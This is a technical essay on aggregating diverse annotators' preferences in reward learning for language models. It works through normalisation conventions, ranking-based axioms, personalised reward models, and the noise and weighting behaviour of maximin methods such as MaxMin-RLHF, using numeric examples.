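Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, take up the long-standing criticism that these theorems assume comparable utilities without justifying the comparison. They start with a good for which t more units always raise each person's utility by t. A utility difference of t then means the same thing for everybody, namely the value of t units of that good. They generalise the good to any family of changes that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, provided that making the same change to two outcomes never reverses how someone ranks them.

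Annotators' consistency isn't a unit of this kind, because it is a fact about each person and not a change to the answers. Money might be one, since a developer could ask how much of their fee each annotator would give up to have the model answer one way instead of another. The rewards would then be in dollars, although a dollar is worth more to some annotators than to others. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a common unit can justify a planner in adding up the differences, not that it measures what people feel.

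More than one unit may qualify, and the choice between them can change which option has the highest sum. For preferences over gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known rules add up comparable utilities in different units: Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Nash product. The Nash product is equivalent to a sum of logarithms, so its unit is a percentage gain. When people's preferences are varied enough, every sum that meets their standard is one of these three or a simple combination of them. Choosing how to normalise rewards therefore means choosing a unit, which the data don't determine.

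### Four practical repairs

Developers can still adopt a convention for comparing rewards. Suppose two annotators have the following fitted rewards for three answers, and the last column shows the reference model's probability of giving each answer.

| Answer | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10% |

The next table shows how well Y serves each annotator under four conventions. The last column shows the single answer that maximin selects under each convention. For regret, this is the answer with the smallest maximum regret.

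| Measure | Annotator 1 at Y | Annotator 2 at Y | Worst-off at Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the reference model | −0.7 | 1.7 | annotator 1 | Y |
| Gain over own lowest reward | 1 | 3 | annotator 1 | Y |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | annotator 2 | Y |
| Regret against own best | 1 | 7 | annotator 2 | Z |

All four remove the unknown constant, but they disagree about whom to protect.

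Measuring gains from the reference model assumes that that model is a fair starting point. Here it mostly gives X, annotator 1's favourite, so a change to Y counts as a loss for annotator 1. If it gave the three answers equally often, annotator 2 would be worst-off at Y, with a gain of −1.33 against 0, and maximin would choose Z. The order of the steps matters too. Park and colleagues subtract the reference model's reward after combining the annotators' rewards. For any given set of reward functions, this subtracts the same amount from every policy's score, so each annotator's constant can still affect the result.

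Comparing people by their gain over their lowest reward assumes that everyone's worst answer is equally bad. The gain also depends on which answers the developer includes. Park and colleagues mention dividing by the lowest reward as a way to adapt the exponential rule. This is risky because fitted rewards can be negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the person's preference. For example, dividing rewards of −2 and 4 by −2 gives 1 and −2.

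Sharing a lowest reward also doesn't make two annotators' rewards fully comparable. Park and colleagues' theorem linking reward aggregation to probability aggregation assumes that all annotators share a lower bound on their rewards. Suppose one annotator's rewards for two answers are (0, 0) and another's are (0, 2), so both have a lowest reward of 0. Combining their rewards at α = 1 gives the second answer a probability of 81%, but averaging their choice probabilities gives 69%. The two methods agree under the convention used earlier for pooling, which shifts each annotator's rewards so that exp(reward), summed over the answers, is the same for everyone.

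Rescaling from 0 to 1 is the only one of the four that also removes the unit. Like pooling, it assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everybody. It also makes the result depend on answers that nobody wants. If a fourth answer, W, is added with rewards of 0 for annotator 1 and −20 for annotator 2, Y is worth 0.77 to annotator 2 on the new scale, up from 0.3. Annotator 1 then becomes the worst-off at Y, and maximin switches to X. A language model can always produce something worse, such as gibberish or abuse, so the bottom of the scale depends on which bad answers the developer includes.

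Regret is the gap between what a person gets and what they would get from the policy that suits them best. Comparing people by regret assumes that each has an equal claim to their own ideal, so it gives the most protection to those with the most to lose. In the example it leads to Z, because annotator 2's regret is 10 at X and 7 at Y, while annotator 1's is never more than 2. In a simulation with 24 parties, Zhong and colleagues found that the parties' average regrets were more balanced under their Nash method than under pooling. They could measure this because they had written the true reward functions themselves. With real annotators, a group's regret could look large merely because its members choose consistently.

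The same problem affects both kinds of gain. Suppose annotator 1 cares as much as annotator 2 but is five times as error-prone. To put their rewards on a common scale, we should divide annotator 2's by five, which gives 0, 0.6 and 2. At Y, annotator 2's gain over the lowest reward is then 0.6 and annotator 1's is still 1, so annotator 2 now has the smaller gain.

I don't expect any single convention to suit every project, but a developer can at least check whether the same group comes out worst under several of them. If one does, it is a much safer candidate for extra weight than a group that is worst off only after rescaling.

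### Using rankings only

Another response is to ignore reward levels and use only each annotator's ranking of the answers. A rule based on rankings has to break one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The Borda count, for example, lets a third answer affect how two others rank. Blackorby and Bossert argue instead for using richer information about well-being, which they see as the most promising escape from the theorem.

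Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge reward learning by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the learned reward to rank one answer above another whenever every annotator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can produce it. In their model, the learned reward and each annotator's preferences are given by weighted sums of an answer's numerical features. They prove that fitting the learned reward's weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both requirements.

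Their counterexample starts with three answers, a, b and c, whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority weights the two features (1, 1) and ranks a first, then b, then c. The minority weights them (−1, 0) and has the reverse order. Every pair splits annotators in the same proportions, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires zero weight on the second feature. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of c a tiny step away in the direction (−1, 2). Both groups prefer this copy to c, because that direction has value −1 + 2 = 1 under the majority's weights and 1 under the minority's. But the fitted weights are positive on the first feature and close to zero on the second, so they rank the copy below c. The unanimous preference has almost no influence on the fit because answers this similar get nearly equal rewards under any moderate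 weights.

Replacing split votes with the majority's verdict doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule of this linear kind that uses only majority verdicts fails Pareto optimality. They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer that wins the most majority contests among the remaining answers that a linear reward can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Despite its name, the rule doesn't take into account how well off anybody is.

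*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025), a short summary of this work by one of its researchers, suggests that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. The practical importance of the counterexample is open to doubt, though, because real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality can still fail for some more flexible models, namely polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a large reward model would contradict a unanimous preference.

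Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards recover Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. They mainly intend the voters to be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and note that agreement becomes increasingly unlikely with many human raters.

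Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much a linear reward must change to meet the two requirements. They add a correction to each answer's weighted sum and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both. Suppose answers a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse. With a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for b, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts b first. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it and keeps all the unanimous ones.

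These corrections exist only for answers that annotators have judged, so a deployed model has to score new answers with the weights alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method that also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong. On a dataset of real deliberations, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit, a modest improvement. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but report that the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

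Nash learning from human feedback avoids a single reward score. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that annotators prefer to any rival at least half the time. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not to Nash's product of gains. Hollender and Kraiczy identify the solution with a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn described in 1984. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues credit the method with optimal welfare guarantees, but it does not protect a minority. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1, 1 and −3 in three groups of equal size. The groups choose A with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 5%, which average 50.3%, so the policy always gives A, even though the reward differences sum to −1, which favours B. Zhong and colleagues note that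 with only two groups, the method agrees with the sum.

### What rankings can guarantee a minority

Pareto optimality helps a minority only where the majority agrees with it, and pairwise majority consistency can harm a minority. In the Pell Grant example, pairwise majority consistency favours the answer the well-off majority prefers, however much the poorer students would gain from hearing about the grant. A reward model could satisfy both requirements and still give the same group its least favourite answer whenever the groups disagreed.

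Rankings can support other guarantees. For example, a developer could find each answer's lowest place in any annotator's ranking, then choose the answer for which that place is highest. Among X, Y and Z this is Y, which both annotators put second. But this rule treats second place as equally good for everybody, so it again compares levels between annotators. Near-copies of one answer can also push another down the rankings.

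A developer could also draw an annotator at random for each prompt and have the model give the answer that person likes best. A group that makes up 20% of annotators would then get its favourite at least 20% of the time on average, and nobody would have to compare one annotator's rewards with another's. However, the model would never give a compromise that is no annotator's favourite. With the two annotators above, it would give X half the time and Z the other half, but never Y.

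## Answers or policies, individuals or groups

Even with rewards on a common scale, a developer who wants to protect the worst-off still has to decide whether to apply that protection to each answer or to what each person gets from the model on average, and whether the worst-off is a person or a group.

### One answer or the whole policy

Suppose two annotators' rewards run from 0 to 1.

| What the model gives | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Lowest |
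|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A half the time, B half the time (averages) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer takes the minimum reward across annotators for each answer, C scores highest, because the mixture of A and B produces only answers that score 0. If the developer first averages each annotator's reward over all the policy's answers and then takes the minimum, the mixture scores highest.

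Park and colleagues combine the annotators' rewards for each answer, then train the policy to maximise the average of the combined reward. Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over prompts and answers, then maximise the lowest of those averages, minus the KL penalty. The two methods can therefore train different models from identical rewards, even when both use the minimum.

The penalty reduces the difference between the two methods but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the first method gives C 96% of the time, while the second gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%. Each annotator's average reward is 0.40 under the first policy and 0.48 under the second. The order of the steps makes no difference under the plain average, so developers face this choice only if they use a different rule.

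Zhong and colleagues also apply their rules to average rewards, but their theory for reward functions allows only policies that always give the same answer to a given prompt. With a single prompt, this restriction excludes the mixture and leaves C. With two equally common prompts that each offer answers like these, the policy can answer one with A and the other with B, and each annotator's average reward is again 0.5.

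However, averaging over prompts can hide a serious failure. A group that gets a reward of 1 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, all medical questions, averages 0.9, so it looks better served than a group that gets 0.8 on everything. A developer can guard against this by applying the rule to each prompt separately. *APPA* (2026), a method for training on feedback from separate groups, combines the groups' rewards this way.

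### The dispute over fair lotteries

Welfare economists have argued about such mixtures since 1967, when Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem. When two people have equal claims to something they can't divide, Harsanyi's impartial observer is indifferent between giving it to the first person and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. If chances should also be shared fairly, the rule should apply to expected rewards.

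Marc Fleurbaey defended the other side in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010). His argument, applied to the example, is that one annotator gets 1 and the other gets 0 however the coin falls, and the minimum ranks that result below C. The developer therefore knows before the toss that C will rank higher afterwards. Both annotators prefer the coin, but only because neither knows who will lose. Fleurbaey would defer to people's shared preference for a gamble only when its outcome will be the same for all of them. For each possible outcome, his criterion finds the level that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Park and colleagues' formula does the same, because the exponential rule with its logarithm gives that common level.

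Diamond and Fleurbaey take the two ways around Harsanyi's theorem described earlier. Diamond drops the assumption that society's preferences follow expected utility theory, while Fleurbaey lets society refuse a gamble that everyone prefers.

Unlike in the economists' cases, the same person may receive thousands of answers from a language model. If an annotator's rewards add up over time, the risk in the mixture soon shrinks.

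| Answers received | Chance that the mixture leaves a given annotator with less than C would |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |

Fleurbaey's objection is therefore much weaker for an assistant that people use every day. It still applies in full to a question that someone asks once, such as whether to go to hospital, and to a coin toss that decides which of two models to release.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a similar case in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while sampling the answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They reject both and argue for reward models that adapt to each user. But if one policy has to serve everybody, there is a good case for sampling,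 because it lowers the average rate of satisfaction only from 51% to 50.02% and raises the minority's from 0 to 49%.

### What the logarithm changes

The logarithm in the exponential rule affects the trained policy when there is a KL penalty. With the answers above, α at −5, β at 0.1 and the same reference model, the policy gives C 87% of the time with the logarithm and 51% of the time without it.

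The rules with and without the logarithm can also disagree when there is no penalty. Suppose two annotators agree about everything, and the model must follow one of two habits on all prompts. The first habit gives both annotators 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The second gives both of them 1 on every prompt. With the logarithm, the first habit scores 1.5 and the second scores 1. Without it, at α = −1, the first scores 0.48 and the second 0.63, so the rule without the logarithm selects the habit that both annotators like less on average.

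The annotators did not disagree here. The plain exponential form penalises variation in rewards between prompts as well as inequality between people. The two forms are therefore guaranteed to give the same policy only when the policy can choose the best answer to each prompt separately and without penalty.

### Individuals, demographic groups and clusters

Chakraborty and colleagues cite a principle about the utility of individuals, but their objective takes the minimum over groups. Zhong and colleagues refer to parties, which may be single people or groups with several feedback providers, and take the list of parties as given. That list matters a great deal because a group's reward is a kind of average over its members.

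Suppose four annotators differ in age and dialect, and a developer has to choose between policies P and Q.

| Annotator | Reward under P | Reward under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, dialect 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Younger, dialect 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Older, dialect 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Older, dialect 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the developer groups these people by age, both groups average 4 under P and 3 under Q, so maximin picks P. An audit by age would show no inequality, although P is useless to half the annotators. If the developer groups them by dialect, the averages under P are 8 and 0, and maximin picks Q. It also picks Q when each person counts separately.

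Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that predefined categories may overlook variation within a group, though they don't measure how much this matters. A developer could instead look for groups in the preferences themselves. In Park and colleagues' clustering method, the developer chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm then fits one reward function to each cluster and places each annotator in the cluster whose reward function best predicts their choices. This could find the dialect divide even if nobody had recorded the annotators' dialects.

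It could also fail to protect an unusual person. The algorithm maximises the average quality of fit, so with 40 annotators, each contributes only a fortieth of the objective. It places someone who fits no cluster well in the closest one, and maximin over clusters then protects that cluster's typical member rather than the unusual one.

More clusters would help, but each would have less data. Park and colleagues' error bound for clustering reflects this trade-off, with one term that grows with the number of clusters and another that shrinks as the members of each cluster become more alike. The bound covers the total shortfall across all annotators. Even a small total could fall entirely on one person, so the bound gives individuals little protection. MaxMin-RLHF relies on a similar clustering step.

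### Learning one person's rewards from few comparisons

Treating every annotator separately avoids the problem of members hidden within a group, but a typical annotator supplies too few comparisons to train their own reward model. The usual solution is to assume that people care about the same few qualities but weight them differently. For example, if the qualities were brevity and warmth, two numbers would describe each person's preferences.

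Park and colleagues start with the features that a pretrained language model computes for an answer, and learn a function that condenses them into a short list. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the items on that list. The algorithm fits the shared function and everyone's weights together, using all the comparisons. For a new person, it keeps the function fixed and fits only that person's weights.

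With 4,096 features, separate linear reward functions for 1,000 people need about 4.1 million numbers. Using eight shared dimensions reduces the total to about 41,000, including eight for each person.

Park and colleagues' bound on how far each person's policy falls short has two main parts. The first is the error from learning the shared function, which shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, whoever supplies them. The second is the error from learning a person's own weights, which shrinks only as that person supplies more comparisons. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid an error of the second kind. Adding annotators therefore helps a developer learn what people care about in general, but not how much a particular person cares about each thing.

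The theorem also assumes that annotators' weights vary substantially in every shared dimension. If only one annotator in a thousand cares whether a screen reader can handle the formatting, that quality may never get its own dimension. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of person a worst-off rule is meant to protect.

Park and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five workers who had labelled the most pairs and gave each an equal share of the training data, 5,373 comparisons. With LLaMA3 8B, both the personalised models and a version with two clusters predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled model (p < 0.006). The gain depended on retraining the upper layers of the language model, since personalising only a final layer did worse. Because all five workers were very prolific, the test shows that individual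 differences can be learned from thousands of comparisons, but not that they can be learned from a handful.

Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties, half of which supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. Fitting all the parties jointly through a shared representation came closer to the best achievable Nash product than fitting each one separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. The simulated rewards had the shared structure that the method assumes.

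The evidence conflicts on how much personalised reward models help when real people each supply little data. Bose and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and had fewer than four training comparisons per person on average. Their low-rank model, which gives each person a personal mixture of shared reward functions, predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, against 62.5% for a pooled model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.0% for the same method on PRISM, 60.1% for a pooled model and 61.8% for its own method. The two teams used different language models, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but a gain of 8.5 points that was not reproduced in a second test is a weak basis for deciding who is worst-off.

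*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new user's weights. This seems optimistic for people with unusual tastes. When Lee and colleagues tested Shenfeld's method on simulated users with very diverse preferences, it predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but 81.1% for new users. A pooled model predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices.

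Freedman also allows negative weights on the shared reward functions, which matters for outliers. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or positive, so their model can't represent someone who wants the opposite of what one function rewards unless another function happens to capture that preference. In Freedman's system, a jury of personal reward models ranks several candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner, so the system works with individuals and single answers.

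Other kinds of data may work as well as preference comparisons. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a ranker that used only a profile of each user's content, and no preference labels, matched the best personalised reward model within noise on three review datasets. However, the test scored answers by their overlap with a reference text, which is a poor guide to whether a particular person is badly served.

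A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between more people and more comparisons from each. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a reward model's error on the whole population can differ from its error on the training data. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater supplies. It is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. Collecting data this way helps a model learn the shared qualities, but a developer can learn very little about a person from one comparison. Finding the worst-off individual requires repeated comparisons from the same people, and so probably a smaller sample of the population.

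### Why the minimum attracts noise

Suppose a model serves 100 groups equally well, and the developer's estimate of each group's reward has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value (1.5 with 10 groups, 3.2 with 1,000). A developer using maximin would then help the group with that estimate at the expense of the other 99, even though it is no worse off than they are.

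The group with the lowest estimate will usually be a small one. If a group is evenly split between two answers, the standard error of one answer's estimated reward lead over the other is about 2/√n after n comparisons, or 0.2 with 100 comparisons and 0.4 with 25. Suppose 50 groups supply 100 comparisons each and 50 smaller groups supply 25 each. The lowest estimate then belongs to one of the smaller groups about 99% of the time, although all 100 groups are equally well served.

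Noise can even make maximin favor a less equal policy. Suppose one policy gives all 100 groups a reward of 5, while another gives one group 3 and the rest 9. The first has the higher true minimum. But if every estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate averages about 2.5 under the first policy and 3 under the second, so a developer using maximin picks the second about two times in three. This happens because any of the 100 groups can get a very low estimate under the first policy, but only one group is near the bottom under the second.

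A moderate α produces a much smaller downward bias than the minimum does. For equally served groups with normal errors, the exponential rule's bias is about half the absolute value of α multiplied by the variance of the errors. That is 0.15 points at α = −0.3 and 0.5 at α = −1, compared with 2.5 for the minimum.

This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' proof of the same error rate for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, because that rate is an upper bound and the rules' actual accuracy can still differ. The bound depends on the party with the fewest comparisons whichever rule the developer uses, and it doesn't account for errors that cancel out in the average.

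Their algorithm also judges each policy by the lowest rewards that are plausible given the data, as Park and colleagues' does. This guards against policies that the comparisons barely cover, but when the goal is to maximize the minimum reward across groups, it makes the algorithm focus even more on groups with little data. If one group's estimated reward is 5, give or take 1, and another's is 4.5, give or take 0.2, the lowest plausible values are 4 and 4.3. The algorithm would protect the first group, although the second is probably worse off. Park and colleagues left this step out of their experiments.

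Sharing information between groups or annotators, as the shared representations above do, reduces the errors at their source. Lee and colleagues also make the model less confident when the shared reward functions that describe a user disagree about a pair of answers. For example, a predicted lead of 2 for one answer, with a variance of 4, counts as about 1.25, which lowers the predicted chance that the user chooses that answer from 88% to 78%. On PRISM, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model.

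A simpler remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the overall average:

shrunken estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the estimate's standard error and τ is the spread of the groups' true rewards, which the developer also has to estimate. Suppose the average is 5 and τ is 1. A small group has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1, and a large group has an estimate of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. Shrinking moves the small group's estimate to 3.5 and the large group's to 3, so the large group now appears worst-off. If all groups were equally well served, τ would be 0 and every estimate would shrink to the average, so no group would appear worst-off.

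Shrinking hurts small groups that really are badly served. If a small group's true reward is 2, the developer now treats it as 3.5 and helps another group first. The developer can't use the formula to distinguish bad service from bad luck in the sample, but can do so with more data. A developer could use one batch of comparisons to find the groups that seem worst off, then collect a fresh batch from those groups before giving any of them extra weight. Chance errors in the first batch won't affect estimates made from the second batch alone.

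## Training a model for the worst-served group

A developer who has a reward function for each group can train the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each. It then repeatedly updates the policy for the group with the lowest average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues begin their case for the method by proving that one pooled reward can't serve a distinctive minority well.

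### What pooling costs a minority

The proof measures disagreement by total variation distance. For a single pair of answers, this is the gap between two groups' probabilities of preferring the first answer. In the earlier example, the 80% majority preferred y₁ with probability 0.9 and the 20% minority with probability 0.1, so the distance is 0.8. Pooling their feedback gives a probability of 0.74, which is 0.16 away from the majority and 0.64 away from the minority. With two groups, a group's distance from the pooled probability is the distance between the groups multiplied by 1 − η, where η is that group's share of the feedback.

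Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to the parameters φ of a reward model that is linear in features of length at most D. With unlimited data,

‖φ(pooled) − φ(group u)‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

ε is group u's distance from some other group j, minus the largest distance from j of any group except u. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. With more, ε is positive only if u is farther from j than every other group is. If three groups are all equally far apart, ε is zero and the bound gives no information, even though the pooled reward may fit none of them.

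Their main theorem turns this mismatch into a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled policy is for a group than a policy trained for that group alone. The last step of the proof has an error. It needs the square of the bound above, but it squares only the denominator and leaves ε(1 − η) as it was. Since ε(1 − η) is at most 1, this makes the printed result too strong. The direction still holds, and under the usual KL penalty the gap has a simple exact form:

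gap = β × KL(pooled policy ‖ the group's own best policy)

In the example, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The pooled policy then almost always gives y₁. The minority loses 2.20 units of reward, the full amount by which it prefers y₂, while the majority loses less than 0.001.

The paper calls the theorem an impossibility result, but when groups disagree, any one policy for all of them, including the maximin policy, falls short of some group's own best. The theorem gives a reason to expect large gaps for small, unusual groups when their preferences are pooled with everyone else's. One would still have to show that maximin distributes the shortfall better.

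### Clustering annotators and updating the policy

MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some labels are missing, in this case each annotator's group. The developer chooses the number of groups, as in Park and colleagues' clustering method. The algorithm then assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes all of their recorded choices together most probable, and refits each model to the comparisons made by its assigned annotators. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

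Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.243, so the annotator joins the first model's group.

Training then runs in a loop. The developer computes each group's average reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest average, and makes one update to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each step can move the model. If a different group then has the lowest average, the next update targets that group. The published algorithm compares the groups' averages directly, even though the reward models are fitted separately and their zero points are arbitrary.

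### What the experiments found

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. The 80% majority wanted positive reviews and the 20% minority wanted short ones. The pooled model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the maximin model wrote positive reviews that were fairly short.

The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 replacing human annotators. Each simulated group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing, and all users in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction. In one pair of groups, group A preferred answers a primary school pupil could follow, and group B preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other pairs set concise answers against informative ones and friendly answers against unfriendly ones. By the fourth round of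 clustering, the algorithm had placed every user in the right group.

The table gives the results for the pupil and PhD groups. Accuracy is how often the pooled reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preference, chose the trained model's answer over the original Tulu2-7B's.

| Training, with ratio of A to B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
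|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the pooled reward model predicts group B's choices less accurately than chance because it has learned group A's preferences, which often conflict with group B's. Still, if both groups judged the same test pairs, the accuracies at 1:1 imply that they agreed on at least 37% of them, since the model can match only one group's choice on any pair where they disagree.

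The evaluation used 50 prompts. If each prompt counts once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points. Group B's 15-point advantage over pooling at 10:1 could therefore be luck. The advantages in the other two pairs were 10 and 11 points, which makes luck less likely, though all three tests used the same prompts.

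The comparison with 10:1 pooling may also overstate maximin's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering only for two groups of equal size and report one maximin result for each pair, so the maximin models were probably trained on balanced data, while most of the pooled models were not. Compared with 1:1 pooling, maximin's advantage for group B shrinks to 8, 2 and 3 points. Group A also gained slightly in all three pairs. Prioritizing one group would normally make results worse for the other, so gains for both suggest better reward models or noise more than an effect of maximizing the minimum.

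The researchers would have needed to train a model on the plain average of the two separate rewards to tell these explanations apart. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* suggests that separate rewards alone could account for much of the benefit. In its controlled setting, learning rewards separately for each preference group raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between groups from 15.9 points to 9.6.

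GPT-4 served as both annotator and judge. Real annotators in a group don't all follow one instruction, so the clustering is unlikely to be perfect for them.

### Maximin as a weighted average

Maximin and weighted averages look like rival rules, but under standard conditions the maximin policy is also the best policy for some fixed weighting of the groups. Let V_g(π) be group g's average reward under policy π, minus the KL penalty, and let the weights λ_g be zero or more and sum to one. Then

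max over π of [ min over g of V_g(π) ] = min over λ of [ max over π of Σ λ_g V_g(π) ]

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem. We can read the equality as a game in which the developer chooses the policy to raise the weighted sum and an opponent chooses the weights to lower it. On the left, the developer moves first, and the opponent puts all the weight on the group with the lowest value. On the right, the opponent moves first. Moving second cannot hurt the developer, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Sion's theorem shows that the two sides are equal if any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed, and if each group's value under the mixture is at least the average of its values under the two policies, weighted in the same proportions. Both conditions hold here when the developer can choose any probabilities for the answers,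 because average reward is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex.

Suppose group 1 gets a reward of 4 from answer P and 0 from answer Q, while group 2 gets 0 from P and 1 from Q. The reference model gives the two answers equally often, and β is 0.1. The maximin policy gives P 20% of the time, which gives each group an average reward of 0.8. A developer would get the same policy by putting 17% of the weight on group 1 and 83% on group 2, then maximising the weighted average reward minus the penalty.

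Group 2 gets most of the weight because it has less to gain, regardless of the group's size. If we doubled group 1's rewards, its weight would fall to about 9%, so any mistake in the common scale for the groups' rewards also distorts the weights. A group that is above the minimum under the maximin policy gets no weight.

The KL penalty gives each weighting a single best policy. Without it, the weights in this example would be 20% and 80%, and P, Q and every mixture of them would have the same weighted average of 0.8. The developer could not tell from the weights alone that the model should give P 20% of the time.

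When the conditions hold and there is a KL penalty, a weighted average can reach any policy that maximin can, but maximin adds a way to find the weights. The MaxMin-RLHF loop finds them implicitly by giving one group all the weight at each update. If the loop settles, the share of updates that each group receives should approximate its weight, so in the example about one update in six would go to group 1. For a real network the identity is only a guide, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their policies.

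### Adjusting the weights gradually

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that builds on Direct Preference Optimization and changes each group's weight gradually instead of switching between groups. Its abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.

At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison and computes the training loss, which is high when the model fits the annotator's choice badly. It multiplies the weight of the annotator's group by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model by an amount proportional to the group's new weight times N/N_g. The factor N/N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws comparisons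 from small groups.

The ratio between two groups' weights depends on the difference between their accumulated losses. With a step size of 0.01 and a difference of 100, the worse-fitted group has about 2.7 times the weight. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap between the worst group's loss and the lowest achievable level shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. Those conditions hold if training changes only the model's last layer.

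This method minimises the largest loss, which isn't the same as raising the lowest reward. Suppose one group splits evenly on every pair of answers and another prefers the same answer 90% of the time. Their lowest possible average losses are 0.69 and 0.33, so the first group can have the highest loss even when the model predicts its even split perfectly. The algorithm would then keep giving that group more weight, even though this can't reduce its loss any further.

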